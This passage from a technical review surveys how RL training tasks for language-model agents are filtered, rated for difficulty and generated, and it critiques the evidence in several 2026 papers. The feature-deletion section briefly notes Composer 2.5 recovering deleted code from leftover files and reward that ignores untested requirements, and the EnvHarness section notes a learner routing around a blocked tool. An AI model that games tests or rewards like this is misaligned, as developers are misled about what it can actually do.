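*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used only the solvability half of the rule. A language model generated command-line tasks, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempted each one 16 times. A task stayed in the pool if at least one attempt passed. This removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255.

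The curator, o3, solved about half of the surviving tasks on every attempt, so its results did little to rank them. Tasks of the same kind were often very hard for the learners. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B solved 4.0 percent of held-out tasks from the same pipeline. If o3 would also solve half of those tasks on every attempt, Llama's average pass rate on that half was at most 8 percent. A learner can therefore almost always fail tasks that the curator always solves, and a developer who removed every task that is easy for the stronger model could lose most of what a weak learner needs.

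Training on the filtered tasks raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on the held-out set from 4.0 to 18.2 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 10.7 to 53.3 percent. On the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0, the largest gain among three trained models was from 1.1 to 6.7 percent. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a much larger project with 45,320 software environments from about 12,800 Python repositories on GitHub. Building the environments cost about $891,000. Sampling trial attempts and using them to filter cost another $576,000.

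GLM-4.7 made all the trial attempts, four per environment, each up to 300 steps long. Fu and colleagues kept an environment if one or two of the four attempts succeeded. They discarded those with no successes as unsolvable or too hard, and those with three or four as too easy. About 9,000 environments passed, one in five, so sampling and selection cost about $64 for each environment kept. Four attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. A task that GLM-4.7 solves half the time would still be discarded 37.5 percent of the time.

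The remaining environments supplied about 13,000 successful attempts, which Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B were trained to imitate. Because this was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, the filter had to remove environments that GLM-4.7 never solved, which provided no successful attempts to imitate. Removing environments with three or four successes was the only choice about difficulty.

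The trained models solved 62.4 and 66.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues checked by people. Fu and colleagues write that filtering by difficulty contributed measurably to these scores, but none of their experiments isolates its effect. Their main comparison is with training on SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of environments, which gave the smaller model 50.2 percent and the larger one 63.4 percent. However, GLM-4.7 attempted the tasks in both collections and the researchers applied the same selection rule to both, so only the source of the tasks differs. A second experiment varies how long the models train. Neither experiment includes a model trained on unfiltered environments or on the easy ones.

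**A test with reinforcement learning.** In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on tasks drawn from OpenSWE. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and used Qwen3.6-27B to screen the tasks. The screening model is from the next generation and probably somewhat stronger, though the gap is much smaller than that between o3 and Llama-3.2-3B. After removing tasks that would not build or grade properly, they had 21,681 left, and Qwen3.6-27B attempted each four times. It never solved 72.7 percent of the unscreened pool and always solved 13.4 percent. They kept tasks with one to three successes, which left 2,699.

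They then trained the learner on four pools of 951 tasks each, with otherwise matched settings, and measured how many validation tasks it solved:

| Training pool | Average solve rate after warm-up |
|---|---|
| Full band, one to three successes in four | 0.671 |
| Upper half of the band | 0.670 |
| Lower half of the band | 0.640 |
| Random sample of the unscreened pool | No improvement on the starting level |

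This is direct evidence that screening by another model can determine whether an agent learns at all from a fixed number of tasks. The likely reason is that a much smaller share of the random sample had mixed results in screening. If the sample matched the pool, only about 130 of its 951 tasks did, compared with every task in the full band. The experiment does not show that the unscreened tasks are harmful, or that an agent with seven times the compute would fail to learn from them.

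The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Some validation attempts failed for technical reasons, and excluding them changed individual results by 0.6 to 5.2 points, about as much as the gap between the two halves of the band. Du and colleagues also don't say whether the "upper" half holds the harder or the easier tasks, so the result doesn't show which of the two is better.

The training records also show that a task's difficulty for one model only loosely predicts its difficulty for another. The learner made eight attempts at each of the 2,699 screened tasks. In the first pass through the data, 44.7 percent of these groups of eight were all successes or all failures, even though every task had produced mixed results for Qwen3.6-27B. This mismatch comes partly from noise, since screening used only four attempts per task, and partly from a real difference between the models.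 By the last pass the share rose to 51.4 percent, because the learner had mastered more of the tasks. Screening with a different model therefore removed most of the useless tasks in advance, but it could not replace measuring the learner during training.

The screening model does not have to be stronger than the learner. In *Vela*, the AllSpark Team (2026) filtered 100,000 tasks about predicting and explaining people's behaviour online. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered each task four times with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the team kept tasks with a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8. The final learner started from the same base model, but the team evaluated it with reasoning switched on. The filter therefore measured difficulty for a weaker version of the learner, and some of the remaining tasks may already be easy for the version that people will use. Each answer's score is also an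 average over several questions, so a task can have a mean of 0.5 because all four answers were half right.

### Rating difficulty without attempting the problem

Reading a task takes far less compute than attempting it many times, so reliable difficulty ratings based on reading alone would save most of that compute. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's ratings of mathematics problems predicted a smaller model's pass rates poorly. Results with newer models and on agent tasks are only slightly better.

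*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could predict an agent's success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically span several files. Each model could read the repository but not run or change any code, and it estimated the probability that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The paper measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

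| Model | Actual success rate | AUROC of estimates made before the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 |

With 100 tasks, the uncertainty is wide, and Claude's 95 percent interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78. The models' estimates were also far too high. Gemini's averaged 99 percent, which leaves almost no room to rank the tasks. Agreement between models didn't help either. All three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

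Overconfidence alone would not ruin a curriculum, because a developer can rescale estimates that are uniformly too high if the ranking is sound. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found somewhat more useful rankings on 1,140 short Python problems. Every model tested overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they could not. However, those problems take a single step, so the models did not have to predict the outcome of a long chain of tool calls.

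A curator also has to judge what a weaker model will find difficult, which is harder than forecasting its own success. The closest evidence comes from education, where *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked language models how hard exam questions would be for students. Larger models were not reliably better. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and telling the models to imitate a weak student did not stop them from using knowledge that such a student would lack. Students differ from weaker language models, but a curator that can easily do every step of a task probably faces the same obstacle.

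GPT-4o made a similar error with programming problems. According to *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), it labelled 83 percent of hard competition problems as easy. It also wrote problems that were meant to be hard, then rated nearly all of them as medium. GPT-4o is an old model, and the reference labels describe difficulty for people, so the 83 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for current curators.

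Some of the trouble may be that language models learn what people find hard better than what a particular learner finds hard at a particular moment. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear predictors on the internal activations of 60 models. The predictors recovered human difficulty labels well, with a correlation of about 0.88 on one set of competition mathematics, but were much worse at recovering difficulty as measured by models' own performance. During GRPO training of a small mathematics model, the predictor of human difficulty became more accurate, while the predictor of model difficulty became less accurate.

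**Ratings tied to measured results.** Predictions improve when a method fits them to real attempts. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, a method that exam designers use to place test-takers and questions on one scale. Each agent i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty βⱼ, and the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

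An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If the task is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27 percent, and at three units to about 5 percent. The method has three steps:

1. It estimates abilities and difficulties from records of which agents solved which tasks.
2. A language model grades every task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easily one can check the result. The grader can see the reference solution and the tests as well as the description.
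3. A regression learns to predict β from these grades, and then supplies a difficulty for tasks that no agent has attempted.

On four benchmarks for coding agents, the predictions for unseen tasks beat a baseline that assumed each agent would succeed at its average rate. Adding embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the task's text and code, improved the predictions slightly further. Here the language model describes the task, and the data determine how much each feature matters. During training, a developer could update every prediction at once by re-estimating the learner's ability from its latest rollouts. But using a single ability score per agent implies that tasks rank the same by difficulty for all agents, which fits poorly with the differences between leading models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

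Other methods predict difficulty from the learner's own results instead of ratings from a strong model. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) measures the learner on a few reference problems and predicts the difficulty of the rest from their similarity to these. Its predictions correlated above 0.7 with measured difficulty throughout training. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) predicts success rates from the training history and reports rank correlations above 0.5. Both tests used reasoning problems with short attempts, and an agent's history would contain less data and take more compute to collect. Still, a few results from the learner itself seem to predict difficulty better than a careful reading by a stronger model.

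*DARE* compared several estimators of problem difficulty while training a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, each time choosing problems with a predicted difficulty of 0.5. Difficulty measured from two independent sets of attempts by the same learner differed by about 0.17 on average, so no estimator could be expected to do much better than that. The existing estimators were all off by more than 0.25, and their errors grew after about 40 training steps. One of them, which asked the learner to judge each problem, consistently overrated the difficulty of easy ones.

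Yet the learner trained using those poor judgments scored 69.8 percent on a test of 500 problems, the same as with *DARE*'s more accurate estimator. With random selection, the learner scored 67.4 percent, or 12 fewer problems solved. Learners using the more accurate estimators reached a given score in fewer steps, so better ratings mainly saved training time in this experiment. That saving would matter more for agents, whose attempts can take half an hour, but the comparison did not include them.

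### Forecasting what a problem leads to

Pass rates measure what a learner can do now, but not what becomes possible once it has learned a particular task. In a survival game, for example, gathering wood may matter little in itself but a lot for making tools that need wood. A curator that understands these dependencies could choose a task because it makes later tasks possible, even if the learner gains less from it directly.

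Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, tested this idea in Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat on nine floors of a randomly generated world. They wrote 256 goals as short texts, from simple ones to goals that need a long series of earlier achievements. The learner was a neural network trained from scratch with PPO, not a language model. The forecaster, Gemini 3.7 Flash, never played the game. It read descriptions of the game, the goals and the learner, and answered two kinds of question before training began:

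- **Which goals help with which others?** For every ordered pair of goals, Gemini judged whether learning one would improve performance on the other or make later training on it more productive. It did this five times with the goals in different orders, and the strength of a link is the share of the five rounds in which Gemini included it.
- **When is a goal ready for direct practice?** For each goal, Gemini either judged that a beginner could start on it or named up to three other goals whose mastery would show that the learner was ready.

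Judging by the batch sizes, all this took about 480 queries for each version of the learner. The forecasts stayed fixed during training, and the learner's results determined how they applied. The baseline method, learning progress, uses the same rule as the automatic teacher in the Minecraft maze and favours goals whose success rate is changing fastest. The new method multiplies that progress by the sum of the goal's own importance and its *downstream potential*, which is itself a sum over the unsolved goals it is supposed to help. Each link in a chain counts for 0.3 times its strength.

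In an invented example, the target is 64 pieces of wood, and Gemini linked 32 pieces to the target in four of five rounds. That link has a strength of 0.8, so the 32-piece goal has a downstream potential of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The 16-piece goal connects to the 32-piece goal with a strength of 1 but not directly to the target, so its potential is 0.3 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072. As soon as the learner makes progress on either goal, the curriculum gives it extra practice on that goal, even though the learner has never collected 64 pieces.

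The readiness forecasts cover goals the learner has rarely or never achieved, where past progress gives no guidance. If Gemini named two goals as evidence in every round and the learner now succeeds at them 80 and 40 percent of the time, the readiness score is 0.6. The curriculum assigned a tenth of the practice using these scores and another tenth at random.

In the first experiment only one target goal counted, and the other 255 were available for practice. These are the mean success rates over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps in the game:

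| Target | Learning progress alone | With both kinds of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished at a similar level, but the one using forecasts reached it sooner. A learner that practised only the target failed completely on all four. Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. The readiness forecasts sometimes sped up progress, but they slowed it for the furnace and did not consistently improve the final result.

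The contrast in the table is partly due to a weak baseline. When all the importance is on one target, learning progress has no basis for ranking the other 255 goals, so it spreads practice evenly until performance on the target starts to change. Any reasonable hint about prerequisites would help. Pappalardo and colleagues also tried shuffling the goal labels in Gemini's map of links, which kept some of the benefit. In the successful runs on the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled map still gave considerable weight to a real prerequisite by chance. The method can evidently tolerate many wrong links if a few important ones are right. Results also varied greatly between the five runs.

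When all 256 goals counted equally, the forecasts helped less. They sped up early learning for a learner restricted to the game's basic actions, but its final performance was about the same as with learning progress alone. About 94 percent of the goals that either method achieved were also achieved by the other. The advantage lasted for a second learner, which could use behaviour it had learned for one goal while pursuing another. With the forecasts, its mean success rate was 31.3 percent, compared with 25.5 percent with learning progress alone, and it had some success on 41.3 percent of the goals, compared with 31.6 percent. Forecasts about how skills build on one another seem to help a learner more when it can reuse its skills.

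This may not carry over to language-model agents. Craftax has a fixed list of goals with fairly clear prerequisites, while the links between thousands of software repairs are harder to name, and a map of every pair would be much larger. The forecasts also covered only helpful effects, so the curriculum could not account for the possibility that practising one goal might damage performance on another. However, the forecaster did not need a successful attempt at any goal, and that does carry over. A forecast can therefore favour a problem that the stronger model has never solved, which a solvability filter would remove.

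## A stronger model as a writer of harder problems

A curator that only selects problems eventually runs out of useful ones. In the invented pool of 1,000 repair tasks, that happens once the learner has mastered the 420 tasks the two-model rule can keep.

Older problem sets can be too easy for a model even before training starts. In *Agentic Proposing*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on two samples from MetaMath, a collection of rewritten mathematics problems, and found pass rates of 85 and 89 percent. When they trained the same model on 10,000 MetaMath problems, its average score on four sets of competition problems fell from 34.2 to 30.8. They attribute the drop to groups of attempts at the same problem that all succeeded. Such groups explain a lack of progress better than a decline, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the loss of exploration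 that they also mention.

A proposer can replenish the supply by writing new problems. Each problem must be hard, and it also needs a correct solution and a verifier that can recognise one. In several prominent systems the proposer is no stronger than the learner, although a stronger model seems the natural choice. These systems use existing tests, larger verifiers or the learner's own attempts to keep the problems sound.

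### Removing working parts

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor selected and created harder tasks throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. One of its methods for creating tasks is *feature deletion*. An agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and deletes code so that a testable feature disappears while the rest still works. The learner then has to reimplement the feature, and the tests determine its reward.

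Suppose an online shop's code contains these two functions:

```python
def subtotal(items):
    return sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)

def total(items, code):
    rates = {"SPRING": 0.10, "STAFF": 0.25}
    return subtotal(items) * (1 - rates.get(code, 0))
```

The repository also has three tests:

```python
basket = [Item(price=40, quantity=2)]

def test_subtotal():
    assert subtotal(basket) == 80

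def test_staff_discount():
    assert total(basket, "STAFF") == 60

def test_unknown_code():
    assert total(basket, "XYZ") == 80
```

The agent deletes `total`. The first test still passes and the other two now fail. The learner receives the remaining code and an instruction to add discount codes, with 10 percent off for SPRING and 25 percent off for STAFF. It can write the feature in any way, and earns the reward if all three tests pass. In a realistic task, the feature might span many files, and the learner would have to work out how the rest of the program uses it.

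With this method, the existing tests serve as the verifier, so the proposer does not have to write one. A program can confirm that all the tests pass on the original code and that only the deleted feature's tests fail after the deletion. The original code is a solution, so no model has to solve the task to show that it is solvable. Deleting a feature is also far easier than rebuilding it, so a proposer can set tasks that it could not solve itself. A solvability filter would throw those tasks away.

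The reward still measures only what the tests cover. No test in the example uses the SPRING code, so a learner that leaves it out gets full reward. Composer 2.5 also sometimes reconstructed deleted code from leftover files.

The difficulty presumably depends on how much code the agent deletes and how much other code relies on it, but Cursor does not describe how it controls the difficulty. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes a variant in which the developer first generates a complex application and then deletes part of it. The tests are presumably generated too, so they are a less independent check than tests people wrote for a real project.

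Neither account establishes that a model stronger than Composer 2.5 wrote or chose its tasks. Robinson calls the smartest model in the system a bottleneck, but his examples are smaller models derived from Composer that judge work and assign rewards. Cursor does not say how much of the improvement came from harder tasks. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from the open model Kimi K2.5, so a better starting model can't explain the improvement. But Cursor also scaled up training and added feedback on individual steps, and either change could have contributed.

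### Adding requirements

Many requests, such as drafting an email, have no tests to reuse. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from an existing prompt and add a requirement when the learner's responses no longer differ in quality. The tutor, which writes the requirements, is Qwen3-8B, a larger and stronger model from the same family as the learner, Qwen3-1.7B.

Before training, the tutor writes a *rubric* for each prompt, which is a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. During training, Qwen3-8B also acts as the judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 on every criterion. The reward is the weighted sum

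s = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_K J_K,

where Jₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. At the start of each pass through the data, the prompts change as follows:

1. The learner writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The tutor compares them. If they are equally good, take the same approach and have no real weaknesses, it treats the prompt as too easy.
3. The tutor appends one requirement to each such prompt, adds matching criteria to the rubric and rescales the weights.
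4. The learner trains on all the prompts with GRPO.

The method keeps the original prompt and criteria in place, so any response that satisfies the longer prompt also satisfies the shorter one. It can therefore only make prompts harder, and it doesn't help with prompts that are already too hard.

One prompt asked for a friendly email welcoming an employee back to work and explaining that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days. Every response scored 100, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from. The tutor then added a request for the specific name of the policy, and the average score on the original criteria fell to 92.5, with a standard deviation of 14.9. But the prompt never gives the policy's name. One response used an unfilled placeholder for the name, and Kim and colleagues count it as meeting the requirement.

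They trained on 4,000 prompts for three passes and averaged five scores from three instruction-following benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.12 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.51 |
| Prompts made harder in advance, without regard to the learner | 50.24 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the learner | 51.04 |
| Whole prompts rewritten, chosen by the learner's scores | 51.04 |
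| Requirements added by the tutor | 51.96 |

Adding requirements to prompts raised the score by 1.45 points compared with keeping the prompts fixed. The published standard errors, between 0.1 and 0.4, come from repeating the evaluation but not the training, so gaps of a point or less are uncertain.

Another test varied which prompts the tutor changed. The full method, in which the tutor normally changed 28 percent of prompts, reached an average of 43.19, counting one score per benchmark. Changing a random 28 percent gave 42.82, and changing every prompt gave 42.13. When the tutor compared responses by Qwen3-8B instead of the learner's own, it changed 47 percent of the prompts and the average was 42.81. These differences are small, but they agree with the evidence from *LEGO-RL* that a problem's difficulty for one model is only a rough guide to its difficulty for another, so a stronger model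 writing problems still has to look at what the learner does.

All of this work involved single written responses without tools. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra edge cases could serve the same purpose in programming tasks, but they did not test this.

### Combining skills

*Agentic Proposing* builds new problems in mathematics, programming and science from a library of skills. Each entry describes a kind of reasoning, how to build a problem around it, how it affects difficulty and which tools might help. The proposer receives several skills, drafts a problem that combines them, checks it by reasoning and running code, and revises it.

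In one case, the proposer had to combine a result about differential equations with one about sequences. The first result forced a function to be zero everywhere, but the draft problem assumed that the differences between successive values of the function approached a positive number. The proposer found the contradiction and rewrote the problem to require a proof that the limit must be zero. It can also discard a skill that does not fit, which it did in 14.5 percent of its attempts. With this option, 82.3 percent of its problems were valid, compared with 68.7 percent without it.

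Jiao and colleagues train the proposer by reinforcement learning. A finished problem earns

r = V × (R₀ + λ(1 − ρ)) if ρ > 0, and r = V × R₀ if ρ = 0.

V is 1 for a valid problem and 0 for an invalid one, R₀ is a base reward, λ sets the size of the difficulty bonus, and ρ is the success rate of a separate model, the *prober*, over 16 attempts. With R₀ and λ both set to 1 for illustration, a valid problem that the prober solves 12 times earns 1.25, one that it solves once earns 1.94, and one that it never solves earns only 1. The bonus grows as the prober's success rate falls, but it also filters for solvability, because the prober must solve a problem at least once for the problem to earn it.

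A committee of three large models (Qwen3-235B-Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and gpt-oss-120B) decides whether a problem is valid. Each model tries to solve it. At least two must label it valid, and their answers must agree unless a second review settles the difference. On 100 samples, the committee's verdicts matched those of human experts 98 percent of the time. The committee makes the problems more reliable, but it tends to exclude those that the three models cannot solve.

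In the main experiment, the proposer and the learner both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so the proposer is not the stronger model. It does get help from stronger models, through the committee that checks its work and a model with 235 billion parameters that helped build its skill library. Its difficulty target depends on the probers rather than the learner. The probers range from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and training moves to a stronger one when the current prober's average accuracy falls below 30 percent. The learner then trains on a finished set of problems.

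With 10,000 of these problems, the learner's average on the four competition sets rose from 34.2 to 38.3. The same number of problems from much stronger models lowered it to 32.8 with GPT-5.2, 33.0 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 31.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. But these models were told to make their problems as difficult as possible and were not trained on how a weaker model performed. When GPT-5.2 used the skill library and the cycle of drafting, checking and revising, the learner's score rose to 36.4. Most of the gap between GPT-5.2 and the small proposer therefore came from the procedure, and the rest may come from training the proposer for difficulty and validity. The comparison does not show that a weaker writer is better, all else being equal.

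A larger learner, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, also improved, from 85.0 to 91.6 percent on AIME 2025, after training on 11,000 problems from a 30-billion-parameter proposer. Neither experiment tested long tasks with tools, where a committee would have to check an environment as well as an answer.

### Changing the environment

A task can also become harder while its goal and verifier stay the same. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, a project led largely from Google, put a layer of software between the learner and its environment. The layer has three kinds of component:

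- A *Stage* changes the starting point by carrying out some actions before the learner begins.
- A *Contract* changes what the learner can do or see, for example by blocking a command.
- A *Chain* joins two tasks, and the learner succeeds only if it completes both.

One task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, is to put a clean mug on a desk. A Stage can hide the mug in a closed drawer, so the learner has to search for it. A Contract can cut the room description to two sentences. A Chain can require the learner to heat a potato and put it on the countertop afterwards. The original verifier still checks the mug, and a second existing verifier checks the potato.

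Keeping the verifier does not guarantee that a solution still exists. A Stage uses only ordinary actions, which the learner can often undo by opening the drawer. A Contract might block the only route to the goal. The method therefore tests each change on the learner:

1. The learner attempts the original task five times.
2. A designer model reads the attempts, diagnoses weaknesses and decides whether the task should become harder or easier.
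3. The designer writes one or more components as code.
4. The learner makes five new attempts with the components in place.
5. The designer accepts, rejects or revises the change on the basis of the success rate and the pattern of failures, for up to five rounds.

The designer's instructions state that an impossible task is as useless as a trivial one, so the designer must loosen the restriction it added if most attempts run out of time. On one software task, Huang and colleagues told the designer that the learner submitted repairs without running the failing test. The designer then wrote a Contract that rejected any submission until the tests had run.

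The team also asked the designer to bring 100 ALFWorld tasks to a success rate between 40 and 60 percent. Measured over ten attempts each, the share of tasks in that range rose from 6 to 80 percent. The second figure is probably too high, because even a task with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would land in that range only 66 percent of the time. The 80 percent seems to include tasks that the designer accepted because they landed in the range by chance. Still, the designer clearly changed the difficulty, since the learner had always or never solved most of the original tasks, and the average success rate fell from 74 to 48 percent.

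**Gains without reinforcement learning.** The main experiments did not change the learner's weights. A model turned the attempts into short written lessons, which the learner could consult on new tasks. The designer used only Stages and Contracts. These are average success rates over three runs, in percent:

| Benchmark | No lessons | Lessons from original environments | Lessons from changed environments |
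|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.7 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 |

The largest gain, 9.0 points, came on ALFWorld tasks with unfamiliar arrangements of objects, where success rose from 61.4 to 70.4 percent. The smaller gains are less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2.7-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

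Every row used the same model as designer and learner, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the first two benchmarks and Gemini 3.5 Flash for the rest, so the gains did not depend on a designer stronger than the learner. But the designer had information that the learner lacked during an attempt, including records of several attempts and their results.

**The reinforcement learning result.** In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for 150 steps, either on original environments or on changed ones. They used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

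| Training environments | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 89.6 | 75.6 | 66.0 |
| Changed | 87.9 | 88.8 | 79.2 | 67.4 |

ALFWorld's standard test sets have 140 familiar and 134 unfamiliar tasks, so these results mean nine more familiar tasks solved and one fewer unfamiliar task. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each condition used only one random seed. The largest gain from written lessons was on unfamiliar tasks, where reinforcement learning produced no gain. The description of these runs does not name the designer, so the runs don't establish whether a stronger designer would help.

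This method can also run out of useful changes. In a longer experiment on software repairs, the designer produced new environments in rounds as the learner's collection of lessons grew. By the third round, the learner succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the training tasks. The designer tried to make these tasks harder, but its changes either left the success rate the same or reduced it to zero, and none passed within the five revisions. A stronger designer might have found changes of intermediate difficulty, but the experiment did not include one.

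Some changes also add obstacles unrelated to the original problem. In one Contract, the usual testing program was reported missing, but the learner found another way to start it. That may teach persistence with broken tools, but it does not make the software fault harder to diagnose.

Most of the computing goes into the learner's attempts. Changing the ALFWorld tasks took about 228 million tokens, more than 99 percent of them in those attempts. The environment must also return to a known state for each trial, so the method can't use a live account where the agent could send email or place orders.

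### Training the system that writes the problems

The *EnvHarness* designer follows written instructions and does not itself learn from the results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the writer alongside the learner. Their writer, which they call a simulator, produces a task together with a reference answer or another way to check the result. The learner attempts n variations of the task and succeeds at k of them, which gives a success rate p̂ = k/n. The simulator's reward is

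R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²),

where α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward falls away from the target. With β = 10 for illustration, the reward is 1 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.54 at 0.75 and 0.08 at 0 or 1. An impossible task therefore earns little, as in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, but without a second agent.

The simulator learns by imitating its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. Training excludes batches whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. Among the remaining batches, the reward varies only between 0.90 and 1 when β = 10, so the cutoff would affect selection much more than the reward formula.

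Guo and colleagues prove that, with enough attempts, the reward ranks tasks correctly by their distance from the target. The guarantee is weak when there are few attempts. If two types of task differ by 0.3 in their distance from the target, the bound on the chance of misranking them is uninformative with fewer than about 70 attempts at each.

The simulator and the learner both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the simulator had no initial advantage. During training, the learner's success rate on the generated tasks rose from about 14 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, and the required answers grew about 49 percent longer. The learner's average on five benchmarks for tool use, question answering and planning rose from 33.0 to 53.6. On ALFWorld, which the team split into single steps for evaluation, its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5. These figures compare the learner before and after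 training, so they do not isolate the effect of the curriculum.

On a function-calling benchmark, training with the trained simulator gave a validation score of 0.458, 12.3 percent better than training with a simulator that wrote new tasks but did not learn from the results. Matching difficulty to the learner therefore seems to help beyond the supply of fresh tasks. Data that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before training gave 0.438, although there was about 3.3 times as much synthetic data. This gap is small, and the two writers differed in both strength and access to feedback, since Gemini was much stronger than the simulator but could not respond to the learner's progress.

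The reward formula has a more basic weakness, because it measures only how often the learner matches the expected result. A task with a wrong reference answer earns full reward if the learner gives that answer half the time. Huang and colleagues raise a related concern that a language model simulating an environment can invent the effects of an action. In their comparison on ALFWorld, lessons from *GenEnv* tasks gave a success rate of 62.6 percent, almost the same as lessons from the original environments.

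**Using a critic to guide the writer.** Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a critic instead and leave the writer unchanged. The critic is a reward model that judges each step of an attempt, and its comments tell the writer what went wrong. For step i of an attempt, the learner's reward is

Rᵢ = O + (λ/m)(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ).

O is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each S is one of m separate judgments of the step, also +1 or −1, and λ sets their weight. The team used three judgments and λ = 1. In a successful attempt, a step with two bad judgments and one good one gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. In a failed attempt, a step with three good judgments gets −1 + 1 = 0. This gives the learner more detailed feedback than a single result for the whole attempt.

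The reward model also learns from Rᵢ. A judgment S receives a reward of Rᵢ × S, so in the first example the favourable judgment receives +0.67 and each unfavourable one receives −0.67. This rewards judgments that agree with the combined evidence from the outcome and the other judgments.

The writer acts when a task leaves the useful range. In the agent experiments, the learner makes eight attempts at each task:

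- If more than 80 percent succeed, the writer makes the task harder. The new version replaces the old one if its success rate is lower but still above 20 percent.
- If fewer than 20 percent succeed, the writer makes the task easier. The new version replaces the old one if its success rate is higher but still below 80 percent.

In ALFWorld, for example, the writer replaced a target object with one that appears less often. For a computer task the learner never completed, it added hints about two mistakes the reward model had identified. Changing the goal of a computer task requires a new verifier, so Wang and colleagues prepared altered versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance.

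A rewrite can pass the acceptance rule by chance. Suppose the learner's true pass rate on a task is 0.9 and it solves the task in all eight attempts. If a rewrite leaves the difficulty unchanged, the learner still has a 57 percent chance of failing at least one of eight new attempts, and the rewrite would then count as harder.

The writer, Qwen3-4B, is smaller than both of the learners that use tools (Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for computer tasks and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ALFWorld). The critic started from the same model as the learner for computer tasks and from a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for ALFWorld. Any help from a stronger model therefore came from the critic in ALFWorld.

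Wang and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, which separates the effect of changing the tasks. The figures are success rates in percent:

| What changes during training | Computer tasks, familiar types | Computer tasks, new types | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Learner | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
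| Learner and reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Learner, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Changing the tasks added between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The gains on new or unfamiliar tasks were the smallest, at 1.3 and 1.8 points, or about two tasks each. The first column is less informative because it probably measures success on the training tasks themselves. The training set and the test set of familiar computer tasks each contain 230 tasks, and the whole benchmark consists of only 230 tasks plus the 139 new ones.

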